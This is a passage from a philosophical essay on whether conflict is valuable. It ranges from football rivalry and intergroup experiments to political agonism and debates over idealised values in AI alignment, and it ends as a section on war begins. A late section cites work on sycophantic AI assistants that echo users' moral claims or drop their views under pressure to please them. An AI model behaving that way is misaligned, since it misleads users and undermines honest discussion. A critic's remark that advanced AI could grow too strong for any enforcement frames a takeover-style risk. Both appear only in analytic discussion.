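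Dixon's ideal supporter was a moderate partisan, who wouldn't want his team to win by cheating and would stop supporting it if it behaved badly enough. Dixon later gave up the claim that partisans are superior, but he still thinks moderate partisans show an admirable concern for their team and are essential to competitive sport.

The philosopher Stephen Mumford, a former Sheffield United supporter who became a purist, thinks partisans miss much of what is worth watching. Archer, who supports Scotland, gives an example from his own experience that counts against him. When Scotland played the Czech Republic at the European Championship, Patrik Schick scored from 54 yards, and his goal later won the award for goal of the tournament. Archer saw only bad defending. He knew at once which Scottish players to blame, but not which Czech player had scored.

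But partisans may see things that purists miss. The philosopher Ray Elliott argued that a purist sees that an attack is likely to succeed, while a partisan feels its menace. Months before Schick's goal, Scotland had qualified for the tournament by beating Serbia on penalties. The goalkeeper, David Marshall, saved the last penalty, then waited about five seconds for the referee to confirm that the save counted. A neutral could sympathise with Marshall, but Scotland's supporters were waiting to learn whether their own team had qualified.

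Mumford thinks most supporters switch between the two ways of watching. But the beauty of a pass often depends on what it does for the team, so a spectator who stopped following the contest would miss much of the beauty. Davis (2018), in *The Purist/Partisan Spectator Discourse*, calls Mumford's partisan a chimera, because caring about a team already involves caring about excellence in its sport. Supporters sometimes behave as Davis would expect. In 2005, some Real Madrid supporters gave Ronaldinho a standing ovation for his second goal in a 3–0 win for Barcelona, their fiercest rivals.

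Partisans also face the objection that they acquire their teams by chance. Archer supports the Scottish club Partick Thistle because his grandmother had a friend who once played for it. Dixon replies that people also meet their husbands and wives by chance, and nobody thinks this makes the marriage worthless. The comparison is helpful but limited, since a club can't love anyone back. It may also be unclear what the supporter is loyal to. Mumford observes that a football club in Bootle folded in 1893, and that the club of the same name which started there in 1954 is a different one. Even a club that never folds eventually replaces its players, managers and owners. Archer and Wojtowicz suggest that loyalty to a club is really loyalty to the other people engaged in the same project. This seems right, and it makes it less embarrassing that supporters acquire their teams by chance, since people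 acquire their neighbours that way too.

The journalist Derek Thompson thinks that instead of staying loyal to one team, fans should shop around as they do for other products, which would put pressure on bad owners. *The Real Fan*, in The Raven, objects that this reduces sport to commerce. *A fair shake for the fair-weather fan* makes a moral case for people whose support comes and goes, arguing that they cope better than partisans or purists when a sport becomes morally tainted.

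In 2018 the United Arab Emirates gave a life sentence to Matthew Hedges, a British PhD student, after holding him for months and forcing him to sign a false confession. Manchester City's owner was the country's deputy prime minister, and many of the club's supporters went online to defend the UAE's courts. Fruh, Wojtowicz and Archer, in *Fans and Fanaticism*, argue that fandom is often a kind of fanaticism, and that it is troubling partly because others can easily exploit it. Archer and Wojtowicz recommend being a critical fan, who stays loyal but will protest against the club or even leave it. No rival was involved in the Hedges case, so giving up hostility wouldn't remove every danger of taking sides.

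### Groups made from almost nothing

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist, wanted to know whether people would favour their own side even without the decades of defeats and insults that old rivals can point to. *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), by Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, describes the experiments, which involved schoolboys in Bristol, 64 in the first series and 48 in the second. The boys guessed how many dots were on a screen, or said which paintings they liked without knowing that some were by Klee and others by Kandinsky. The experimenters then assigned each boy to a group at random, but told him it was based on his answers.

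Each boy sat alone and divided small sums of money between two other boys, whom he knew only by a number and a group. He couldn't give himself anything, and he had no reason to dislike the other group. In the first series, boys still favoured members of their own group.

The second series was designed to find out what the boys were trying to achieve. Suppose a boy has to choose one of these divisions:

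| Own group's member | Other group's member | Lead for own group |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | +6 |
| 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 19 | 25 | −6 |

A boy who wants the most money for everyone combined, or just for his own group, should choose the bottom row. A boy who wants his group to be ahead should choose the top row, although his group then gets 12 fewer points. The total for everyone had no significant effect on the boys' choices. Their own group's total had some effect, but the clearest influence was their group's lead over the other, and they accepted less money for their own group to increase it.

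These boys had even less to disagree about than two sets of football supporters. By 1985, Lemyre could cite more than 20 experiments that supported the result. But it may depend on having exactly two groups. When Hartstone and Augoustinos (1995), in *The minimal group paradigm*, used three, they found no significant bias. With two groups and a column of numbers, the task looks a lot like a match, which schoolboys know they are supposed to try to win. Tajfel and colleagues discussed the result in terms of social norms about how to treat another group. If the boys were following such a norm, their wish for a lead was more like a player's wish to win than like hatred.

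A football league has many clubs, but each match has only two. During a match, a supporter may feel much more opposed to the other side than the season as a whole gives him reason to be.

### The boys at Robbers Cave

Muzafer Sherif, another social psychologist, thought that hostility comes from competing for things that only one side can have. In 1954 he tested this on 22 boys, aged about eleven, at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. The researchers chose boys who were as alike as possible, each from a different school. The boys lived apart in two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and then competed in a tournament for prizes. Soon they were burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins. The researchers then gave the groups tasks that they could do only by working together, and the hostility faded.

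*The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) describes how staff encouraged the conflict that many textbooks treat as proof that ordinary boys turn on each other when they have to compete. It draws on the researchers' records and on interviews with staff and with boys who had been there. The men who were supposed only to observe supplied the matches for the flag-burning and were present while the boys planned their raids. They also inflated scores to sharpen the rivalry. O. J. Harvey, who organised the camp, had picked athletic boys because he expected them to be more competitive. He told Perry that the staff deliberately let the Eagles win because some of the team were homesick and might have left if they had lost.

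Robbers Cave was Sherif's third attempt, after camps in Connecticut in 1949 and New York State in 1953, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave*. In 1953 the boys made friends before the staff separated them into two teams. After one game the winners congratulated the losers on their sportsmanship, and a senior counsellor called them "soft". Staff pulled down a tent in the hope that one team would blame the other. Then a boy found a notebook full of observations, which confirmed a rumour that the adults wanted the boys to fight. The boys became angry with the staff, and Sherif wrote the study off as a failure.

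In her later book on the experiments, Perry concludes that Sherif set out to confirm his theory rather than test it, according to Australian Book Review. That seems fair, but the boys at Robbers Cave did carry out the raids, with little encouragement. The camps suggest that a contest between two groups can lead to hostility when the adults in charge allow and encourage it. The failed camp suggests that a contest isn't enough when the boys already like each other. Professional sport also has adults who profit from a feud, such as broadcasters who advertise a match by emphasising how much the two sides hate each other.

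Tajfel and Turner (1979) concluded instead that a real contest can be enough to set groups against each other but is not necessary. In Sherif's camps the organisers arranged the conflict, everyone knew about it, and one group had to lose. The Bristol experiments had none of these features, yet the boys still favoured their own group.

### Does attachment require hostility?

William Graham Sumner, who popularised the word "ethnocentrism", claimed in 1906 that loyalty to one's own group and hatred of outsiders grow together. The psychologist Gordon Allport disagreed in 1954. He thought people become attached to their own group before they have any view of other groups, and that hostility can strengthen the attachment but isn't needed for it.

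Brewer (1999) reviewed the evidence in *The Psychology of Prejudice* and sided with Allport. She and Donald Campbell had studied 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, nearly all of which thought themselves more honest, friendly and trustworthy than the others. If Sumner had been right, the groups that thought best of themselves would have kept other groups at the greatest distance, but the correlation was almost exactly zero. One person they interviewed said that "we have our ways and they have their ways".

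Brewer also reports that the bias in experiments like Tajfel's nearly disappears when people have to hand out penalties instead of rewards. They will give their own side more, but they are reluctant to make the other side suffer. But the boys in Tajfel's first series of experiments favoured their own group when handing out penalties as well as rewards.

Most of these experiments don't let people choose between helping their own side and hurting the other. *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation* (2008) introduced a game that does. Each player gets some money and can put part of it into either of two pools. Both pools benefit the player's own group, but one also takes money from the other group. A player who only wants to help their own group has no reason to use the harmful pool.

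Researchers later tried this game on German football supporters. They matched supporters of a club such as Borussia Dortmund with supporters of the same club, a club they had no special feelings about, or an old rival such as Schalke. People were generally unwilling to pay into the harmful pool, which took money from the other group. In a second version, players chose between helping only their own group and helping both. Hostility had more effect on this choice, especially between old rivals, and supporters were quite willing to leave rivals without money.

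Baseball fans seem less kind to their rivals. Lehr (2017) studied supporters of the Boston Red Sox and the New York Yankees and found that they often valued the rival's losses more than their own team's gains. The teams compete in the same division, so a loss for one helps the other, but the pattern extended to matters that did not immediately affect the competition. It was strongest among fans whose own team was behind. These findings are compatible with the German ones because fans can enjoy a rival's misfortune without being willing to pay to cause it.

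Brewer's own account explains why sport might be a hard case. She thinks people want to belong to a group and want it to be distinct, so it needs outsiders but not enemies. Groups can all think well of themselves if each values something different, but when they share a single measure of success, such as a league table, one can move up only if another moves down. Brewer also thinks groups get on better when their memberships overlap. A City supporter may work with United supporters and be married to one. In Glasgow, where football has traditionally followed the division between Catholics and Protestants, rival supporters are more likely to belong to different religious communities too.

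Attachment without hostility can still do harm. Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014), in *With malice toward none*, argue that favouring one's own group plausibly causes more discrimination in the United States today than hostility does. A manager can discriminate by giving jobs to people like himself without disliking anyone. Cheering only for your own team is much less harmful, because the other team's supporters don't need your cheers.

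### What a reflective supporter could keep

Whether a supporter could drop the hostility and keep the attachment depends partly on what counts as hostility. It could mean hating the rival's supporters, enjoying the rival's defeats, or wanting to beat any opponent at all.

The hatred looks the easiest to lose. A Schalke fan once described Dortmund's supporters as simply bad people. On Brandt's test, he would have to picture the actual supporters, who differ from Schalke's mainly in having grown up about twenty miles away, and his opinion would probably not survive. In the German experiments, people were generally reluctant to do harm, except when the other group was defined by its moral views. That fits the idea that serious hostility usually depends on a belief about what the other side is like. A supporter's knowledge that he chose his club by accident, which he probably had all along, should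 weaken that belief without weakening his loyalty.

Wanting to beat somebody is much harder to remove. If Archer and Wojtowicz are right that supporters unite around wanting their team to win, then a group without opponents would be a different kind of group. The members could form a choir and keep the singing, the company and the pride in their town, but they would no longer dread defeat or feel the relief of escaping it in the last minute. Opposition is a necessary part of what is good about supporting a team, as it is in a match between friends. The other team doesn't have to be an enemy, though. British ice hockey crowds often applaud the visitors, and booing them is unacceptable.

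Supporters also enjoy the defeats of a special rival, and they may be unable to do without one, because so much of what they share concerns it, including their songs, jokes and best memories. Lehr's results also suggest that, for some fans, the rival's failures matter more than their own team's success. A partial test came in 2012, when Celtic's rival, Rangers, collapsed financially and had to restart in the bottom division. The two clubs didn't meet in the league for four seasons, and Celtic's supporters went on supporting Celtic. Their attachment can therefore outlast regular matches against a rival, but this doesn't show that it could outlast the rivalry, because they still remembered Rangers and could laugh at them.

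Harsanyi would exclude the laughter to the extent that it is pleasure in other people's misery. But some of it may be closer to Nguyen's striving play. Two brothers who support different clubs can insult each other all afternoon and then share a taxi home. Each wants the other to care about losing, because otherwise the teasing would be pointless, but neither wants the other to be unhappy for long. A reflective supporter could keep this kind of hostility, because he can drop it when the match is over. He couldn't give the same reason for keeping the hostility of the Lazio supporters who held up a banner about Auschwitz at a match against Roma, a club with a relatively large Jewish following.

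Brewer's evidence somewhat supports the view that the attachment would survive without the rivalry, but most of it compares different groups or different people. A correlation of zero across 30 groups shows that strong loyalty doesn't generally come with strong hostility, but not what would happen to a particular Yankees fan who stopped disliking the Red Sox. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same supporters for years and see whether those who lost their dislike of the rival also began to skip their own team's matches.

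## Party politics and lasting disagreement

Someone who joins a political party usually has a cause, unlike many football supporters. She may want higher pensions or lower taxes, and she works to beat the other party because it stands in the way. If all its members agreed with her tomorrow, she would apparently have everything she wanted, whereas a football supporter whose rivals gave up the game would have lost something. Political conflict therefore seems to be an unwelcome part of getting good laws, and an AI that could find laws everyone would accept on reflection would save people a lot of trouble. Several political theorists think something would be lost if it did, though most of them are defending something other than conflict itself.

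### Politics as an end in itself

Hannah Arendt came closest to treating politics as valuable for its own sake. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she distinguished labour, which keeps people alive, from work, which makes lasting things such as tables, and both from action. People act, in her sense, when they speak and start things among equals, and in doing so they show who they are. Labour and work are done for what they produce, but the point of action is the activity itself. In her essay *What Is Freedom?* she compared politics with dancing and flute-playing, which leave no object behind.

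Hannah Arendt's model of politics was ancient Athens, where citizens competed to distinguish themselves in public. She found something similar in the American Revolution. In *On Revolution* (1963), she argued that colonists went to town meetings partly from duty and self-interest, but mostly because they enjoyed discussing things and making decisions. They called this "public happiness".

Arendt thought action was possible only among people who see the same world from different positions, because people who all thought alike would have nothing to say. But people can differ without trying to defeat each other, and some of her favourite examples of action, such as founding a republic by mutual promises, are cooperative. In a 1954 lecture, later published as *Philosophy and Politics*, she said that constant rivalry had poisoned the Greek cities with envy and hatred. So she thought political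 action was valuable in itself, but contest is at most one part of it.

Arendt had tried to keep questions of poverty and economics out of politics proper, and her critics asked what that left to talk about. At a conference in 1972 her friend Mary McCarthy, the novelist, asked what people would discuss once they had a constitution, since speeches have to be about something. Arendt admitted that she asked herself the same question.

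Jon Elster made a related objection in *The Market and the Forum* (1986). He argued that people get enjoyment and education from politics only as by-products of trying to decide something that matters. Politics differs in this way from Nguyen's striving play. A politician who took up a pensions bill just for the struggle, and dropped it cheerfully after the vote, would be treating other people's security in old age as a game.

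Elster's point limits what politicians should aim at, but it doesn't show that political action has no value of its own. A surgeon, for example, should care more about curing the patient than about operating, but performing surgery may still be part of what makes her life good.

### From enemies to adversaries

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, argued in *The Concept of the Political* (1932) that disputes become political when people divide into friends and enemies. To Schmitt, an enemy belongs to a group so opposed to one's own that the two might end up killing each other, though he needn't be wicked or personally hateful. Schmitt denied that war was the aim of politics and presented his account as description. But he wrote that a world without the possibility of such a fight would have only competitions, intrigues and entertainment. Leo Strauss, who reviewed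 the book the same year, detected contempt in that passage and concluded that Schmitt was recommending the political as well as describing it.

Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, accepts from Schmitt that people will always divide into "us" and "them", but denies that the others must be enemies. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) she distinguishes antagonism, which is conflict between enemies, from agonism, which is conflict between adversaries. An adversary is someone whose ideas you fight but whose right to defend them you accept. For example, a socialist and a free-market liberal may both believe in liberty, but the socialist thinks a man isn't free if he must take whatever job he can get, while the liberal thinks he isn't free if the state takes half his wages. Mouffe expects one side to win for a while and the other to try to reverse the result, because she doesn't think argument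 will settle the dispute.

Agonism in Mouffe's sense allows a great deal of shouting, as long as each side accepts the other's right to take part. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026), a study that separates attacks on opponents from criticism of their positions, notes that its category of calm criticism covers only part of what she would allow.

Mouffe defends political conflict partly because she thinks full agreement is impossible. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) summarises her view as being that every consensus excludes somebody. That may be true, but conflict can be unavoidable without being good. She also thinks it is dangerous to pretend that conflict has ended. In *On the Political* (2005), she connected the success of Jörg Haider's far-right Freedom Party in Austria, which won 27% of the vote in 1999, with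 the long period in which the two main parties had governed together, which let Haider present himself as the only real opposition. If she is right, open conflict between moderate parties has instrumental value because it prevents a worse one. Austria is weak evidence for this, because it is only one country and its voters had other reasons to support Haider, including worries about immigration.

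Mouffe's remaining reason is that citizens hardly govern themselves unless they have real alternatives to choose between. On this view, democracy needs opposition, and would need it even in a country where the far right had no chance of success. But the argument supports disagreement only between adversaries who already accept liberty and equality in some form, and Mouffe doesn't give people who reject those values the same standing. Her critics reply that her account still rests on consensus. She partly accepts this, and calls the shared commitment a "conflictual consensus".

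### Hearing the other side

The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire argued in *Justice Is Conflict* (1999) that conflict is part of justice. Plato had compared a just city to a well-ordered soul, in which every part does its job and none rebels. Hampshire thought no mind or city is ever like that. He expected people to go on disagreeing about what a good life is, because they grow up with different memories, languages and imaginations. When a person thinks hard about what to do, he considers opposing arguments, much as a court or council hears opposing parties.

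Hampshire thought that people who can't agree about the good can still agree on a rule of procedure, the legal principle *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"). Suppose a town closes its high street to cars because parents want it safer, although shopkeepers expect to lose customers. If the council heard the shopkeepers and followed rules that both groups recognise, the shopkeepers have received a kind of justice, even if they still think the decision is wrong. If an infallible computer had announced the same closure without hearing anyone, they would have grounds to complain that they weren't heard.

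For Hampshire, then, the hearing is part of justice and not just a way of finding out what is just. That doesn't make the dispute good, any more than the value of medicine makes illness good. Hampshire's better reason for accepting conflict is that it comes from the variety of human imaginations, which he valued and which no one could remove without great loss. On that view, the quarrel over the high street is an unwelcome result of something good.

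### In defence of parties

Neither these theorists nor most earlier philosophers say much in favour of parties. George Washington warned of the dangers of party spirit in his 1796 farewell address. Nancy Rosenblum set out to reverse this tradition in *On the Side of the Angels* (2008). A country contains thousands of separate grievances, and voters can't choose among them all. Parties gather people who care about farm prices, schools and the navy into two opposing sides, which lets them vote a government out. Rosenblum stresses that parties help create this division and don't just reflect an existing one.

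Rosenblum also admires partisans, which is less common. A good partisan knows that her party is only part of the country and that it will sometimes lose and have to hand over power. A revolutionary who claims to speak for the whole people accepts neither. Rosenblum even prefers the partisan to the independent voter, who keeps his judgement free but does little to help build a majority.

Russell Muirhead, who has written with Rosenblum, defends party loyalty in *The Promise of Party in a Polarized Age* (2014). Large reforms can take decades and survive several defeats, so somebody has to remember what the party is for and be patient. Muirhead recognises that loyalty can also make people ignore facts, and he is wary of partisans who care only about winning. His good partisan resembles Dixon's moderate football supporter, who sticks with his team but whose loyalty has limits.

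Their defence makes organised rivalry necessary to a particular form of government. Millions of people probably could not choose their rulers in elections without something like parties. But the Athenians filled most offices by lot and had no parties in the modern sense, so a people can govern itself without them. Whether parties are worth having therefore depends on whether elections are better than the alternatives, and that depends largely on the results each produces.

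Most partisans probably also lack the attitude Rosenblum describes. In *Affect, Not Ideology* (2012), Shanto Iyengar and colleagues compared American surveys from different decades. In 1960, about one person in twenty said they would be displeased if their child married a supporter of the other party. By 2010, about half of Republicans and a third of Democrats said so. People can object to such a marriage without wanting to take away the other side's right to vote, but their attitude still falls short of Rosenblum's ideal.

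Suppose the party member with her pensions bill goes through an idealisation like Brandt's and pictures a country where her own party always governs unopposed. She would probably recoil, but mainly because her party might be wrong about something and would certainly become corrupt. If she could be sure that it would never do either, she might be content for the other party to have the right to stand and lose every time. She would then want opposition to be possible without needing anyone to oppose her party, just as ministers are usually happy when their bills pass unopposed.

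### Politics as a way of reaching good decisions

Many democratic theorists would say the minister is right to go home happy. Jürgen Habermas, the best-known of them, thinks laws are legitimate when everyone affected could accept them in a free discussion where only the better argument counts. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), Joshua Cohen described an ideal discussion as one in which people aim for an agreement everyone has reason to accept, and vote if they can't reach one. These theorists value fierce argument because it exposes bad reasons, and they would count it a success if the argument ended.

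In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people understand their beliefs properly only if they have to defend them. He nevertheless expected the number of settled questions to grow as humanity improved, and he thought this was good. People would then lose the benefit of facing real opponents, so he wanted teachers to find a substitute that would present objections as forcefully as an eager opponent would. If a substitute is good enough, opponents are valuable as a means to understanding, not in themselves. Arendt couldn't accept this substitute, because a citizen arguing with a teacher's exercise isn't acting in public.

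Those who value politics for its decisions also have a mathematical reason to worry about parties. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of them is even more likely to be right, and its chance rises with the number of voters. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of choosing the better of two policies, their majority will choose it about 98% of the time. Suppose instead that 50 of them always follow one party leader and 50 follow another, and that each leader has the same 60% chance of being right. The last voter decides whenever the leaders disagree. In effect three people are voting, so the majority is right only about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648).

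A defender of parties can answer that leaders often know more than their followers, and that voters without a party wouldn't judge independently either, since they watch the same television. Mouffe would deny that most political questions have a right answer for the majority to find. How to balance liberty against equality does seem to have no right answer, but politicians also have to deal with questions that seem to have one, such as whether a particular bridge is safe.

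Theorists want citizens to keep an open mind and take part in politics, but the two may also be hard to combine. Diana Mutz reported in *Hearing the Other Side* (2006) that Americans who often talked politics with people they disagreed with knew more about the reasons on the other side, but took less part in politics. They may have been less sure of their views, or unwilling to upset their friends. A country of good listeners, in Hampshire's sense, might therefore have trouble finding people to campaign.

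### An argument against removing conflict

In three posts on the internet forum LessWrong between August and October 2025, the AI researchers David Manheim and Ram Rachum turned agonism into an objection to idealising human values. They argue that most plans for aligning AI with human values treat disagreement as a defect to remove, and they name CEV as one of the proposals that assume or require people's values to converge. In the future they fear, an AI adapts everything to each person's wishes. People pick up and drop cultures as they please, nobody has to compromise because nobody gets in anyone's way, and rank becomes mostly decorative. They think it is good for people's values to conflict because these tensions give life meaning, and they want AI to help communities handle their disputes and maintain their norms.

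Manheim and Rachum call this a conservative view, meaning that it presumes in favour of existing rules and barriers. They give the example of a child who wants to stay up late. The child attacks one rule at a time, and each rule looks hard to justify on its own. If the parents give way whenever they lose an argument, they eventually have no rules left and lose the family life they wanted. Manheim and Rachum expect that an AI that looked for sources of friction and removed them one at a time would do the same to a society.

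This argument is close to Moore's point about wholes and their parts, and it is a fair reason not to judge each quarrel or prohibition in isolation. But it can be used to defend any rule equally well, including pointless or cruel ones, so someone who accepts it still needs a way to tell which frictions matter.

In their second post they add that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem cannot be avoided, so people must choose between living with conflict and erasing the losers' values. Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings can meet a few modest conditions and always give a consistent result. The problem can arise with as few as three people. Suppose Ann, Bill and Cath live in a town that can afford one project. Ann ranks the park first, then the school, then the road. Bill ranks them school, road, park, and Cath ranks them road, park, school. Two of the three prefer the park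 to the school, two prefer the school to the road, and two prefer the road to the park. Whatever the town builds, a majority would have preferred another project.

The theorem supports agonism less than it seems to. It applies to methods that use only the order in which people rank the options, whereas CEV is supposed to take account of how strongly people want things. If Bill badly needs the school and the other two barely care, the town has a good reason to build it. In addition, the theorem shows only that adding up preferences is difficult, which gives Ann, Bill and Cath no reason to be glad that they disagree.

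Rachum (2025) described the last of the posts, *12 Angry Agents, or: A Plan for AI Empathy* (2025), in his newsletter, *Research update*, as an attempt to design an AI with empathy. The post draws on the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which a jury starts out voting 11–1 to convict a boy of murdering his father. The prosecution relies partly on witnesses who heard the boy threaten to kill his father. During a quarrel, the angriest juror shouts the same threat at another juror without meaning it, and the rest see that the boy might not have meant it either. Manheim and Rachum suggest training several AI agents together and adding noise to an agent's neural network whenever its reward falls too low, so that it performs worse, as a person in pain does. The other agents would then learn to take its pain into account. Manheim and Rachum call this a wild guess.

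Here conflict is valued as a means to just decisions. A film is also poor evidence that it leads to them, since the screenwriter decided who was right. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that in real American juries, the side with a majority on the first ballot nearly always won. If the agents behaved like those jurors, the lone dissenter would usually give in.

### What the critics said

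Readers of the first post raised several objections on the forum. One was that it misunderstood CEV, which doesn't depend on people agreeing about a lot on reflection, though Yudkowsky may have predicted that they would. On this reading, the procedure would give no answer if humanity's wishes didn't cohere at all, and if they cohered in part, the AI would help with that part. CEV also doesn't stop people from settling a dispute themselves when doing so matters to them. And if people remained conservative on reflection, the result would be conservative too.

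Manheim accepted that CEV could work like this in principle. He worried more about how people would approximate it in practice, because they expect disagreement to dissolve. He also argued that if the agonists are right, any method meant to resolve conflict efficiently will destroy something people value.

The same reader thought this was far too strong, because it would condemn democracy, markets, mediation and the ordinary rules of negotiation, which all resolve conflicts more efficiently than fighting does. The reader asked whether Manheim wanted people to wage war instead of talking. Manheim replied that he certainly didn't think conflict was good in itself, and that he had written at length about the benefits of avoiding it. He thought only that solutions might be destructive if they eliminated a conflict by bypassing the people involved, who would otherwise have had to solve the problem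 themselves.

That reply gives up the boldest of the three claims about conflict and leaves a more interesting one. Suppose two neighbours are quarrelling over a hedge. An AI predicts that after a month of argument they will agree to cut it to six feet, and sends a machine to cut it tonight. A human mediator would have taken the month and got the same hedge. If the neighbours have lost something, it is the chance to work the matter out with each other, and perhaps the better understanding that would have come from it. But a couple planning a garden together would have a similar complaint if an AI predicted their choices and planted everything overnight, although they had never disagreed. Manheim therefore seems to be defending people's part in running their own lives, which is close to what Arendt valued, and conflict is only one occasion for it.

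The value of working through a disagreement also depends on what it is about. In their second post, Manheim and Rachum compare handing humanity's problems to AI with leaving a chess game early and letting an engine finish it. The comparison is apt where taking part is most of the point, as it may be when a village decides how to celebrate its anniversary. It is much less apt where people just want an answer. For example, two countries that both claim a river may be very glad to have someone else settle the dispute before anyone is killed.

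Another critic objected that the authors had ignored what makes disagreement bearable at present. People depend on each other for nearly everything and do very badly outside society, so they put up with neighbours whose values they dislike. No single person can overpower the police and the courts either. An advanced AI might need nobody and be too strong for any enforcement. The critic thought this was why people who work on AI safety want AIs and humans to disagree about values as little as possible. Another reader argued that communities which kept their old barriers would lose out economically to those that didn't, and that only a ruler with absolute control of the world could protect them, which conservatives presumably don't want.

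The authors largely agreed with the diagnosis. They thought advanced AI as developers now pursue it would probably preserve nobody's values, and said the post was about which future to aim for, not how to get there. That is reasonable for a first post, but the objection about dependence is serious for any agonist. Mouffe's adversaries accept each other's standing partly because neither can get rid of the other. Millidge listed similar conditions for competition to produce kindness, including roughly equal power. If one side could win permanently without losing anything, only principle would give it a reason to respect the other.

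In another exchange, a reader suggested that conservative norms suit scarcity and would matter less in a rich world. One of the authors replied that people would have just as much conflict, because they want scarcity and conflict and would find new things to fight over. This is hard to reconcile with the worry that AI will remove conflict from human life. If people want conflict that much, they would presumably ask the AI to leave them some. But the quarrels they invented might mean less without real hardship behind them.

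### Disagreement as a fact to manage

In *Societal and technological progress* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues also reject the search for one set of idealised values, but on different grounds. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they were giving their own opinions. They say much writing on AI alignment, including Yudkowsky's, relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would end up agreeing. They compare it to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which holds on a flat surface but not on a sphere. Geometers can work without Euclid's assumption, and Leibo and colleagues think people can likewise make AI safe without assuming convergence.

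Leibo and colleagues instead borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who likened moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours. The patches are communities whose values differ and will continue to differ. The stitches are conventions and institutions such as courts, traffic laws and parliaments. Members of opposing parties can pass a budget without coming to share each other's values, provided they follow the rules of the chamber. When a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, the values of two communities conflict, and society needs a way to handle the dispute that doesn't depend on converting either side. Leibo and colleagues therefore want different communities to shape the AI systems they use, within broader limits, and many overlapping authorities to oversee those systems. An assistant for comedy writers could then tell jokes that would be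 out of place on a technical support line.

They support all this partly with evidence that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. This is good evidence about people as they are, but weaker evidence about CEV, because nobody has ever had as much knowledge and reflection as Yudkowsky imagined. But they also argue that trying to find and impose a single set of values could become coercive, since whoever does it will be tempted to dismiss people who don't fit. That danger exists whether or not perfect reflection would eventually lead everyone to agree.

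None of this makes disagreement valuable in itself. Leibo and colleagues call institutions "pragmatic tools" for living together, and they judge them by whether they stop quarrels from getting out of hand. They say they want to resolve conflict, and that stable coexistence is a precondition for flourishing. They do think that tension between groups that depend on one another gives those groups a reason to compromise, but that is an instrumental benefit. Nothing in their argument implies that it would be a loss if everyone freely came to agree. Manheim and Rachum would be alarmed by such agreement, because idealisation worries them more the better it works, whereas much of Leibo and colleagues' case against idealisation depends on its not working.

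Defenders of CEV replied to both in much the same way. In a comment on the forum version of *Societal and technological progress*, a reader said that CEV doesn't impose coherence on anyone. One of the paper's authors answered that values aren't fixed in advance, because people get them largely from the conventions and institutions around them. He argued that people inside a culture struggle to tell which of their values everyone shares and which are local. If a group of AI researchers measured where humanity's values cohere, people elsewhere might be unable to tell the result from an imposition. He accepted that this objection applied to every practical version of CEV and not to the abstract idea, but added that the abstract idea has no effect until someone puts it into practice.

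Parties illustrate what he meant. If Rosenblum is right that they help to create the divisions they fight over, then a voter's views on farm prices and the navy go together partly because a party once put them together. Extrapolating her wishes wouldn't necessarily separate those views, and if she had grown up under different parties, she might have reached different views on reflection. If an AI had to choose a political history for her before it could say what she really wanted, it would be taking a side.

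Other comments raised possible limits of the quilt. One reader thought some practices are moral atrocities, however central they are to a culture, and wouldn't compromise with them. Leibo and colleagues allow for condemning extreme acts such as war crimes, but they regard the condemnation as a principle that people defend for practical reasons, not as a timeless truth. Another reader expected AI to outthink all of humanity within about ten years, and was disappointed by the discussion of how chatbots should behave in different settings. The paper would guard against that kind of power by keeping any single person, company or AI from accumulating too much of it. If people could manage this, it would preserve the mutual dependence that makes disagreement tolerable.

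### AI that leaves disagreement visible

More recent work on AI and disagreement has mostly shifted from what a superintelligence should aim at to how present systems behave in an argument. Developers train AI assistants partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that assistants should do more than produce a variety of opinions across many conversations. When a user makes a disputed moral claim, an assistant shouldn't just repeat it back. If it disagrees, it should be able to maintain its view under pressure, and if it changes position, the user should be able to tell whether it did so for a reason or to please them. The paper bases this on philosophers such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who thought that some conflicts between values are real and that people should face them openly.

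*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) comes from the other side of the political argument, since it argues that AI should help large numbers of people reason together. Its recommendations are nevertheless much the same. It warns against premature consensus and cites a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, which found that summaries written by language models tend to underrepresent minority views and change with the order of the contributions. It also acknowledges that people may not enjoy what it recommends, because many prefer to have their opinions confirmed and avoid quarrels.

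Designers have borrowed from Mouffe more directly. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* describes the "Agonistic Arena", a metaphor that Alfrink and colleagues proposed in 2024 for public AI systems whose decisions citizens can challenge. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) uses AI agents to stage disagreements, which are meant to help novice designers notice their own assumptions and think again. It cautions that exposing tensions doesn't automatically improve a design, and that inviting people to object can become a token gesture.

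These designers want conflict for what it reveals, which puts them nearer to Mill than to Arendt. An AI agent playing a dissatisfied customer is the kind of substitute opponent Mill asked for, and it has no standing for anyone to respect. Such tools are as useful to people who hope for agreement as they are to agonists. If 4,000 residents comment on a plan to close the high street and a summary leaves out the 300 shopkeepers who oppose it, the council will believe that the town agrees. An AI meant to act only where people's wishes cohere could make the same mistake.

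## War and the virtues it is said to need

War is the hardest case for anyone who thinks conflict is good in itself. Whatever is good about conflict in general should be present in war too, yet people on the losing side can lose their homes or their lives. Few serious writers have claimed that war is good in itself. Most of its defenders say it is necessary for something else, such as a healthy state, comradeship or courage.

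### The health of states

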